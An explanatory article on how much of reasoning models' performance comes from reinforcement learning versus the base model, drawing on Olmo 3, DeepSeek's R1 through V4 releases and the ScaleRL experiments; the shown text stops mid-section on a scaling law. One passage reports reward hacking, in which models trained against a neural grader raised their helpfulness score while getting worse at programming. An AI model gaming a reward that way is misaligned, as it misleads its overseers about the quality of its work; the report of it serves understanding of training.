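# How much of a reasoning model's performance comes from reinforcement learning, and what labs disclose about the base model

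## What a base model is and what can improve a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers first train a network to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further, mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), to solve problems. If a company's new model beats its earlier one at mathematics, the company may have run more RL on the same base, built a new base, or let the model write longer answers. Its public documents often don't make clear which of these it did.

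Even exact figures for how labs divide their computing power would not show how much RL improves a model either, because a training stage's share of compute can differ from its share of the improvement. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis on the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pretraining falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while RL and the other training done after the base model rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates, and Lambert took the chart from a news site.

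### The training stages

Pretraining starts with a network whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are random, and trains it on a very large body of text and code split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the network predicts held-out text by averaging a penalty that grows as the probability it gave the actual next token falls. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

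The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because the institute published the data and the saved weights (checkpoints) from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with 32 billion weights was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens.

Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. For Olmo 3, it meant 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, and then, for the 32B model, another 100 billion with many long documents. The team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning, and it calls the resulting model "base", so Olmo 3 Base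 had already been trained on examples of reasoning before post-training began.

These two stages largely set a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A later cutoff in model B suggests that it was trained on newer text, but the developer could have used that text to train a new base or to train an old one further.

Post-training is all the training done after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce finished answers to a set of prompts. Olmo 3 32B used about 2.25 million such examples, and most of the reasoning in them came from two other companies' reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The Olmo team removed examples that mention other developers or cutoff dates, which was sensible because a distilled model can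 learn to repeat the other model's stated cutoff. For the same reason, a model's stated cutoff is weak evidence of its actual one.

RL with automatically checked answers needs problems and a way to check solutions, but no worked solutions. The model writes attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first widely known reasoning model, describes such rewards, with one part for a correct answer and another for following the required format. The result is the same network with altered weights, which now tends to produce reasoning that ends in correct answers.

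The Olmo team inserted one more stage before RL, preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. It published scores for the 32B model after each step, here up to its initial release:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
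| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

By these numbers, RL added a point or two in mathematics, and the 0.8-point gain on AIME 2024 is not much larger than the run-to-run variation of about 0.5. But the fine-tuning examples came from reasoning models, and at least one of them, R1, got its skill from large-scale RL, so the scores in the first column partly reflect RL that another company had already done.

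### One reinforcement-learning update

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's runs. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

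Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero across the 16 attempts. The update raises the probability of the 4 correct attempts and lowers that of the 12 wrong ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt includes a mistake that the model later recovered from, the update therefore reinforces the mistake too.

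A toy model with only three kinds of attempt shows how the update affects each one. Of the 16 attempts, 3 are correct by algebra, 1 is correct by drawing a diagram, and 12 are wrong. The model's starting probabilities equal those shares, and the update changes the logarithm of each kind's weight by 0.1 times that kind's summed advantage divided by 16. Algebra then goes from 18.8% to 19.9%, the diagram from 6.3% to 6.5%, and wrong attempts from 75% to 73.7%. The correct method that was already more common gains more, even in proportion to its starting probability. The update does not directly raise the probability of a correct method that none of the 16 attempts used. Real updates also limit how far one step can move a probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. Training repeats the step thousands of times over many problems.

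A single success among 16 attempts earns a larger advantage, about +3.87. If none or all of the attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant that discards such groups. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 contain no correct attempt, compared with about 1% if it solves the problem 25% of the time.

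### Where a gain can come from

Between model A and model B, a developer can have changed any of the following, alone or together:

- The base model, through a new pretraining run with a larger network or with more or better data.
- The amount of mid-training, by taking an existing base further on mathematics, code or long documents.
- The RL, through more steps, harder problems, more reliable checking or a better algorithm.
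- Distillation from a stronger model, which may belong to another company or may be one that the developer never released. Lambert describes a common recipe of 2026 in which a developer trains several specialist models by RL and then distils them into one.
- Inference compute, meaning the computation spent at the moment of answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by RL directly on a base, averaged 77.9% on AIME 2024 with single attempts and reached 86.7% by majority vote over several attempts, with no further training.
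- The tools around the model, such as a search engine, a place to run code, or the program that feeds results back to it.

Changes in inference compute and tools can raise a published score without changing the model's weights. The effect of inference compute is also hard to separate from that of RL in practice. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during RL training, so versions of the model with more RL also used more compute per answer.

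### Why the effects do not add up

A reasoning model's gain cannot be split into points from the base model and points from RL, as an experiment with two small base models shows. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied identical RL to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Both models started at a similar low score. After 250 steps, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen gained most of its final score during RL, but the RL cannot explain its lead over Llama, because both models had the same RL. How much comes from RL therefore depends on whether the trained Qwen is compared with Qwen before RL or with the trained Llama.

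Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to habits in the base models' output. Qwen already checked intermediate results and abandoned approaches that failed, while Llama rarely did. When they first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, the same RL raised its performance to Qwen's level, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Fine-tuning on filler text of the same length had no such effect. Continued pretraining on mathematical text selected for these habits also let Llama match Qwen.

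Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *OctoThinker* with mid-training on a larger scale. They trained Llama models on more than 200 billion further tokens and then applied RL, after which the models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. More mid-training led to better results after RL, though the benefit often did not show in the model's test scores before RL. Two base models with similar benchmark scores can therefore respond differently to the same RL.

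The interaction has a mathematical form in Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small models on records of human chess games and then ran RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Their fitted law is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C₀)

where R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, L the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and C₀ a fixed reference amount. If pretraining and RL simply added up, g would be a constant, and a tenfold increase in RL compute would be worth the same number of points on any base. Instead g grows with the logarithm of T (the correlation is 0.84). A model with more pretraining scores higher at a given amount of RL and also gains more from each further tenfold increase. The law holds only before scores level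 off; on easy puzzles the strongest models have little left to gain and their slopes flatten. The same pattern appeared in a language model with a billion weights that the team trained on mathematical text.

RL also achieves very little when pretraining included too little relevant data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built their own arithmetic word problems so that they knew exactly what each training stage contained. RL carried a skill over to a new story setting when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0% or 0.1%. At equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

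Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that a model can perform every step of a task reliably and still gain nothing from RL if it never combines the steps into a full solution. A modest number of supervised examples of full solutions was enough to get RL working. This is what one would expect from the arithmetic of empty groups, and it fits the finding in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) that a base model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries, predicts its pass@k after RL. The effects have the same direction in all these experiments, but the models are all small, and the size of the effects at the scale of a commercial system is unknown.

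### Three meanings of "the same base"

Saying that two models share a base can mean that they started from exactly the same weights. Outsiders can check this when the weights are public. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the OLMo 2 models, compared two published copies of one checkpoint and found them bit-for-bit identical in the four blocks of weights it examined. If two models share a base in this strict sense, any differences between them arose later.

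The claim can also mean that the developer continued the same pretraining run. The OLMo 2 team did this on a small scale, loading the checkpoint from step 1,907,359 and the internal state of the training algorithm, then running the mid-training from there. A model made this way descends from the old base but can differ from it greatly. Shen and colleagues took their 14 mathematical checkpoints from a single run, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and the later ones did better after the same RL. A developer can also combine several continuations of the same model. For OLMo 2 7B, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the team continued one pretrained model three times, each on 50 billion tokens in a different order, and averaged the three results.

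In the loosest sense of "same base", the developer trained the same architecture on the same data recipe again, from new random weights. The two models should behave much alike, although their individual weights differ. A shared architecture alone does not make two bases the same, though the two claims are easily confused. The Olmo 3 team kept most of OLMo 2's design and settings but rebuilt the data, and it trained the 32B base on fewer tokens in total (under 6 trillion against 6.6 trillion). On the team's own collections of tests, the base model's score before any post-training rose from 53.9 to 61.9 in mathematics and from 20.5 to 39.7 in programming. Some of that gain may reflect tuning towards those tests, but the score also rose from 8.2 to 21.8 on a programming test that the team held back until release.

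## DeepSeek: successive reasoning models on a published base

DeepSeek built its 2025 reasoning models on a base with downloadable weights and documented much of the training that followed. No other commercial line of models comes as close to an experiment that changes the post-training while keeping the base fixed. R1-Zero, R1 and R1-0528 all start from the same checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3-Base. V3.1 starts from a further-trained version of that checkpoint, and V4 uses a new base.

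V3-Base dates from December 2024. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, puts the whole training of V3 at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $5.5 million. "V3" without "Base" refers to the chat model that DeepSeek made from this base with ordinary fine-tuning and RL. V3 is useful to compare with R1 because it has the same base but didn't go through R1's long RL on reasoning problems.

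### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with no supervised stage

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3-Base. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, since people tend to leave their checking and second thoughts out of a finished solution. The model's only instruction in how to reason was a fixed template that required it to write its reasoning before its answer.

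DeepSeek trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, using 32 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. It penalised the model slightly for drifting from a reference copy, but replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could end up far from V3-Base.

Fixed rules scored the two equally weighted parts of the reward, accuracy and format. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning problems because, in long RL runs, models find ways to get high scores from such a grader without doing the task. DeepSeek later documented a case of this with a network that scored helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

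During the run, the average pass@1 score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, accuracy soon reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels and rose from about 55% to about 90% on the hardest. The starting scores help explain why RL could work here without a supervised stage. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, about 93% of its groups of 16 attempts contain at least one correct answer, so the algorithm nearly always has a correct attempt to reinforce.

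The reward included no term for length, and *DeepSeek-R1* presents the steady growth of the answers as something the model developed by itself. But DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after it, and both the score and the answer length jumped at the change. Some of the rise to 77.9% therefore came when DeepSeek allowed more computation per answer.

The higher length limit may also bear on the paper's best-known observation, an "aha moment" in which the model stops partway through a problem and starts again. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training, although longer answers would contain more of them anyway. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after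 step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But the last increase came so close to when DeepSeek raised the limit that longer answers could account for part of it.

### What V3-Base had already read

R1-Zero had no supervised stage, but its base model had been trained on many worked solutions. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and says it added no synthetic data. But it found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. The pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and RL then selected and reinforced the good ones.

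V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of its reasoning model o1. If the cutoff is accurate, the model-generated answers in its training data came from earlier chat models, and R1-Zero did not learn its long reasoning from o1's outputs. Still, the experiment tested RL only on a base trained on other models' explanations of their solutions, and a base trained only on human text might respond less well.

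AIME 2024 took place early that year, before the cutoff, so its problems could have been in the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, including about six million in mathematics alone, but acknowledges that this filter can miss paraphrases. CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, is a cleaner test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for V3, so memorised problems cannot explain most of the improvement.

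### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1, which it meant for general use, in four steps:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples. These were correct R1-Zero solutions that human annotators and V3 had rewritten in a more readable style. The result was a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. It ran RL on Dev1 much as it had for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.
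3. It collected correct solutions from the RL-trained checkpoint, added general data such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on the resulting 800,000 or so examples. This produced Dev3.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of RL on Dev3, adding general instructions and rewards for human preferences only in the last 400. This produced R1.

All six models in the table below come from V3-Base, and the scores are DeepSeek's own.

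| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
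| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek made Dev3 from V3-Base by fine-tuning alone, and it already scored 78.1% on AIME 2024. The final RL stage added 1.7 points. That gain understates RL's contribution, because most of Dev3's training examples came from a model trained with RL. Olmo 3's scores are misleading in the same way, except that other companies had done the earlier RL.

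Passing the skill on also took little text. By DeepSeek's averages, the 800,000 examples amount to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of V3-Base's pretraining data. Dev1, trained on only a few thousand examples, scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.6% for V3-Base at the start of R1-Zero's run. One reading is that V3-Base could already do most of the mathematics and needed to learn how to work through problems. The small amount of text doesn't prove this, because the examples also contain the results of R1-Zero's search for solutions.

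The gains from V3 to R1 are largest where DeepSeek ran the most RL. R1 leads V3 by 40.6 points on AIME 2024 and 29.7 on LiveCodeBench, but by only 7.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. DeepSeek says it had not applied large-scale RL to software engineering, because checking each attempt takes too long. Scores on a factual recall test rose by 5.2 points in English but fell from 68.0% to 63.7% in the Chinese version. Because both models share the same base, this pattern is fairly good evidence that RL caused the gains in mathematics and programming.

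The size of the RL gain depends on which model R1-Zero is compared with. On AIME 2024, R1-Zero scores 62.3 points higher than V3-Base, which had not yet been trained to answer questions, and 38.7 points higher than V3, which had. Both comparisons are correct, and both include the effect of R1-Zero's much longer answers.

### What the reinforcement learning cost

DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, or about 198 hours on 512 chips. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 took another 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000.

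That total is about 5% of the 2.788 million hours that went into V3, and R1-Zero alone accounts for 3.6%. This small addition to the training compute raised the AIME 2024 score by some 60 points, so a stage's share of compute can differ from its share of the improvement. The full cost of a model like R1 is higher than $294,000, because that figure excludes the V3-Base model it requires, the staff, and the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with 30 billion weights and on different chips.

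### R1-0528: a higher score and twice the tokens

In May 2025, four months after R1, DeepSeek released an update called R1-0528. DeepSeek's English release note (2025) listed better benchmark results, fewer hallucinations and support for function calls, but did not mention the base model. However, Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025) relays a company announcement that the model still used the V3 base of December 2024 and that more computing power had gone into post-training. ModelScope, a Chinese site that hosts models, told its users that only the post-training method had changed, and NVIDIA's developer page, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, also lists V3-Base as the base model.

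These accounts probably all come from DeepSeek, so their agreement adds little evidence. But the scores fit the claim. MMLU-Pro, a broad test that depends heavily on knowledge, rose only from 84.0% for R1 to 85.0% for R1-0528, while AIME 2024 rose from 79.8% to 91.4%. A new base trained on much more text would probably have raised the knowledge score further.

The main result in DeepSeek's model card for R1-0528 is on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 70% with R1 to 87.5%, while the average number of tokens used per question rose from 12,000 to 23,000. DeepSeek attributes the gain to deeper thinking. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*, DeepSeek also credits more computing power and better algorithms in post-training in the card.

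The two explanations are compatible, since the new training presumably made the answers longer, but they don't show how much of the gain depends on the extra length. RL may have made each step of reasoning more reliable, in which case R1-0528 would beat R1 even if it used only 12,000 tokens per question. Or RL may mainly have taught the model to reason for longer, so that it checks more results and tries more approaches with about the same skill as before. In that case, R1 might have come close to 87.5% if it had been made to reason for as long. Both effects probably contributed, because a model has to learn how to use a longer answer well.

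The two averages cannot separate these possibilities, because the training and the answer length changed together. Testing both models under the same token limits, say 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 per question, could separate them. If R1-0528 scored higher at every limit, its reasoning would be better token for token. If the models matched up to some limit and only R1-0528 kept improving after it, the gain would come from using longer answers. More computation can raise a score by itself, as majority voting did for R1-Zero.

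R1-0528, the better model, used about 26,000 tokens per correct answer on AIME 2025, roughly 50% more than R1's 17,000. DeepSeek also raised its cap on answer length, from 32,768 tokens in the original R1 paper to 64,000 in the R1-0528 model card. Scores taken from the two documents therefore reflect different limits as well as different models.

### V3.1: more pretraining on the same checkpoint

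V3.1, released in August 2025, is a single model that can answer with or without a chain of thought. DeepSeek states on its model card that the new base, V3.1-Base, builds on the original V3 checkpoint. DeepSeek continued training that checkpoint on 630 billion tokens with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then on 209 billion with texts of up to 128,000. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes the same method for V3. There, the first phase was a tenth as long and the second less than a third, which implies about 63 billion tokens each.

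The 839 billion tokens of extra text are less than 6% of V3's pretraining, but training on them took about as much compute as all of R1's post-training. V3 took roughly 188,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, the extra text would take about 158,000 hours, compared with 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. This estimate is rough and probably low, because long texts usually take more compute per token. Wang and colleagues found that 200 billion tokens of mid-training changed how well Llama models responded to RL. Their models were far smaller and their data were chosen for mathematics, so the result may not carry over to DeepSeek's models. Even so, V3.1-Base cannot count as the same starting point as V3-Base.

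With its chain of thought switched on, V3.1 scores close to R1-0528. It is 0.9 points higher on AIME 2025 (88.4% against 87.5%) and 4.8 higher on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, but 0.9 lower on GPQA Diamond and 1.8 lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. DeepSeek describes the quality as comparable and the responses as faster. It gives no token counts, so readers cannot tell whether the model writes less or generates tokens faster.

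V3.1 improved far more on tasks that involve using tools. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.6% for R1-0528 to 66.0% for V3.1, and the score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 5.7% to 31.3%. DeepSeek credits post-training for the better use of tools. The extra pretraining could also have helped, because an agent's record of commands and results is a long document. The score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 8.9% to 30.0%, but this gain is harder to interpret because DeepSeek ran R1-0528 through a fixed search procedure that it did not use for V3.1.

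V3.1 also shows how much a model's score can depend on the length of its answer when the weights stay the same. On AIME 2025 it scored 49.8% without a chain of thought and 88.4% with one. The 38.6-point difference is more than twice the gain from R1 to R1-0528. It isn't due to inference compute alone, since V3.1 had to learn in training how to use a chain of thought. But if one company published only the first score and another only the second, the same model would appear to be two models a generation apart.

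DeepSeek published V3.1-Base along with V3.1, so an outside lab with enough chips could run the same RL on V3-Base and V3.1-Base. This would separate the effect of the extra pretraining from the effect of the new post-training, which comparing the finished models' scores cannot do.

### V3.2 and the move to V4

V3.2 followed in December 2025 with a new attention mechanism, DSA, which reduces the compute needed to process long texts. Attention is the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it, so V3.2 differs from V3.1 in architecture as well as training. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company says that more compute brought the model's reasoning scores to a level comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-5, and that a large set of synthetic tasks improved its use of tools. A variant with still more compute, V3.2-Speciale, reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads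 in mathematics and informatics.

DeepSeek is unusually direct about V3.2's shortcomings. It says the model has narrower world knowledge than leading proprietary models because DeepSeek used less total training compute, but it claims parity with GPT-5 in reasoning. This fits the earlier results, in which RL on V3-Base greatly improved mathematics scores but barely changed factual recall. DeepSeek also reports that V3.2 typically needs more tokens than Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro to produce answers of the same quality, so some of its standing against rival models depends on longer answers.

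DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. V4 is a new base, so the comparison that runs from R1-Zero to R1-0528 does not extend to it. The company compared V4-Pro directly with V3.2 on questions that require a web search, but a win for V4-Pro could come from the new base, its post-training or both.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also compares two ways of using search with the same model. V4-Pro answered 196 easy factual questions twice, once as an agent that ran its own searches and once from retrieved documents. The agent's answer was better on 110 questions, worse on 43 and tied on 43. The weights were identical, so the whole difference came from how the model used search, not from training.

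Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* lists V4.1-Flash-1017, a later member of the family, as an update to V4.1-Flash with improved reasoning and shorter outputs. If measurements confirm this, longer answers cannot explain the improvement, which makes the comparison easier. The base, the RL and distillation from a larger model would all remain possible explanations.

### The releases side by side

| Release | Stated starting point | What changed | Score change | Token change |
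|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (January 2025) | V3-Base | RL only, 10,400 steps | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% | Answers grew throughout; ceiling raised from 32,768 to 65,536 |
| R1 (January 2025) | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on outputs of RL-trained models, and two stages of RL | AIME 2024: 39.2% (V3) to 79.8% | About 12,000 per AIME question |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | V3-Base | More compute and better algorithms in post-training | AIME 2025: 70% to 87.5% | About 12,000 to 23,000 per AIME question |
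| V3.1 (August 2025) | V3 checkpoint, trained on 839 billion tokens of longer texts | Longer pretraining, new post-training, optional chain of thought | AIME 2025: 87.5% to 88.4%; SWE-bench Verified: 44.6% to 66.0% | Faster responses claimed, no counts |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | V3 line | New attention mechanism, larger compute budget, synthetic tool tasks | Reasoning comparable to GPT-5, by DeepSeek's account | More than Gemini-3.0-Pro for equal quality |
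| V4 (preview, April 2026) | New base | Base and post-training together | No comparison with the base held fixed | No comparison with the base held fixed |

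## Long reinforcement-learning runs on open models: ScaleRL, ProRL and Olmo 3.1

DeepSeek put more RL compute into R1-0528 than into R1, but it also changed its algorithms, and the answers roughly doubled in length. Measuring the effect of more RL alone requires keeping the starting model, problems and algorithm fixed as the run continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments, run mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips and produced a training recipe they call ScaleRL.

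The longest ScaleRL run lasted 7,400 steps and took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion weights. DeepSeek used almost as many GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, but on older chips and on a model that uses 37 billion weights for each token. The ScaleRL model therefore received far more RL compute for its size than R1-Zero.

### How the ScaleRL experiments worked

Before RL, the team fine-tuned the 8B model on about 32 billion tokens of written-out reasoning. These experiments therefore measure RL's gains over a model that could already reason at length, as with Olmo 3 and unlike R1-Zero.

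The RL used Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In the standard set-up, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per step and could write about 14,000 tokens per attempt. If its reasoning ran too long, the software forced it to answer by inserting a sentence saying that time was up.

The team kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. After every 100 steps, the model attempted each of them 16 times, and the team measured progress by the pass rate, the average share of correct attempts. A score on the training problems could partly reflect memorised answers, because a long run repeats those problems many times.

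The team first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combined the best ones and tested the combination in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, it trained the 8B model and Llama 4 Scout with this combination for much longer. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, 17 billion, for each token.

### A curve with a ceiling

The pass rates followed an S-shaped curve when the team plotted them against the logarithm of compute:

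R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate after that much compute. R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For illustration, with invented values of R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.45 at 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.573 at 100,000 and 0.597 at a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 12.3 percentage points. The second adds 2.4, although it uses ten times as many additional GPU-hours.

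To test the law, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of the long 8B run and used it to predict the rest. The fit put the ceiling at a pass rate of 64.5%, and the pass rate followed the predicted curve up to 100,000 hours. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the run up to 45,000. The S-shape matters for these predictions, because a power law, the usual form for pretraining, put the ceiling of the 8B run at 100% when the team fitted it to the same data.

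These tests are easier than they look because they start late on the curve. By the fitted values, the 8B model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, and Scout had made about 90% of its gain by 16,000 hours. The experiments show that the law can predict how a run levels off, but they are weaker evidence on whether a fit to the steep early part of the curve would predict the ceiling correctly.

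Based on the same numbers, the second half of the long run (the last 50,000 hours) added only about 5% of the total gain, which is at most 3 points regardless of the starting pass rate.

### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

In the short runs, several choices seemed to raise the ceiling A, including numerical precision. One set of chips generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and their software computes slightly different probabilities for the same token. The algorithm divides one probability by the other, so small mismatches distort the update. When the team calculated the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers on both sets of chips, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

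The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight changes, also affected the performance ceiling. With DAPO, a popular variant of DeepSeek's algorithm, the model can stop learning from a token once its probability has moved too far. An alternative called CISPO limits each token's influence but keeps every token in the update, and it reached a much higher ceiling. The ceiling also rose when the team dropped problems on which all 16 attempts earned the same reward, and when it stopped using problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

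Other choices mainly changed how quickly training approached its ceiling. Usually, the chips that generate answers finish a batch with one version of the model before they receive the next. With PipelineRL, they receive new weights as soon as the weights are updated, even in the middle of an answer. PipelineRL reached a similar ceiling with much less compute. Different ways of normalising the advantages made little difference to either the ceiling or the speed.

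In the 16,000-hour runs, the team started from the full ScaleRL recipe and put back one older choice at a time. This time, all the versions reached about the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin the team had estimated from three identical runs. They differed mainly in speed, with an exponent B of 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO.

One explanation is that a run of 4,000 hours is too short to locate a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues prefer another explanation, that several of the choices guard against the same instabilities, so a recipe can lose any one of them and still work. As evidence, they found that the 32-bit fix still helped on Scout with the rest of the recipe in place. Both explanations could be partly right, and either way it is risky to attribute a higher ceiling to a single algorithmic change.

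The ceiling moved when the team allowed longer answers, used larger batches or changed the model. The table's last column is calculated from the fitted values.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A | Share of total gain made by 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard set-up | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 97% |
| 8B, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 66% |
| 8B, batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 66% |
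| Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 90% |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed the model's improvement at first, so a developer who compared only short runs would have rejected both. Training on attempts of up to 32,000 tokens raised the performance ceiling by 3.5 points, though it also increases the compute the model uses at inference.

Changing the model had the largest effect. Scout's ceiling is 6.5 to 10 points above those of the 8B runs, and Scout overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute. Once the 8B run had levelled off, a different base model helped more than another 50,000 hours of RL. Scout differs from the 8B model in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

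Some recipes fail before performance reaches its ceiling. The team also ran a version of DeepSeek's recipe, which became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more answers hit the length limit. In runs with the smaller batch size, performance typically fell and did not recover once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off. A lab may therefore stop an RL run because of a fault in its method, before the base model has learned all it could.

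### A law without a ceiling

Several papers from 2026 use a simpler law:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × log(C/C_ref)

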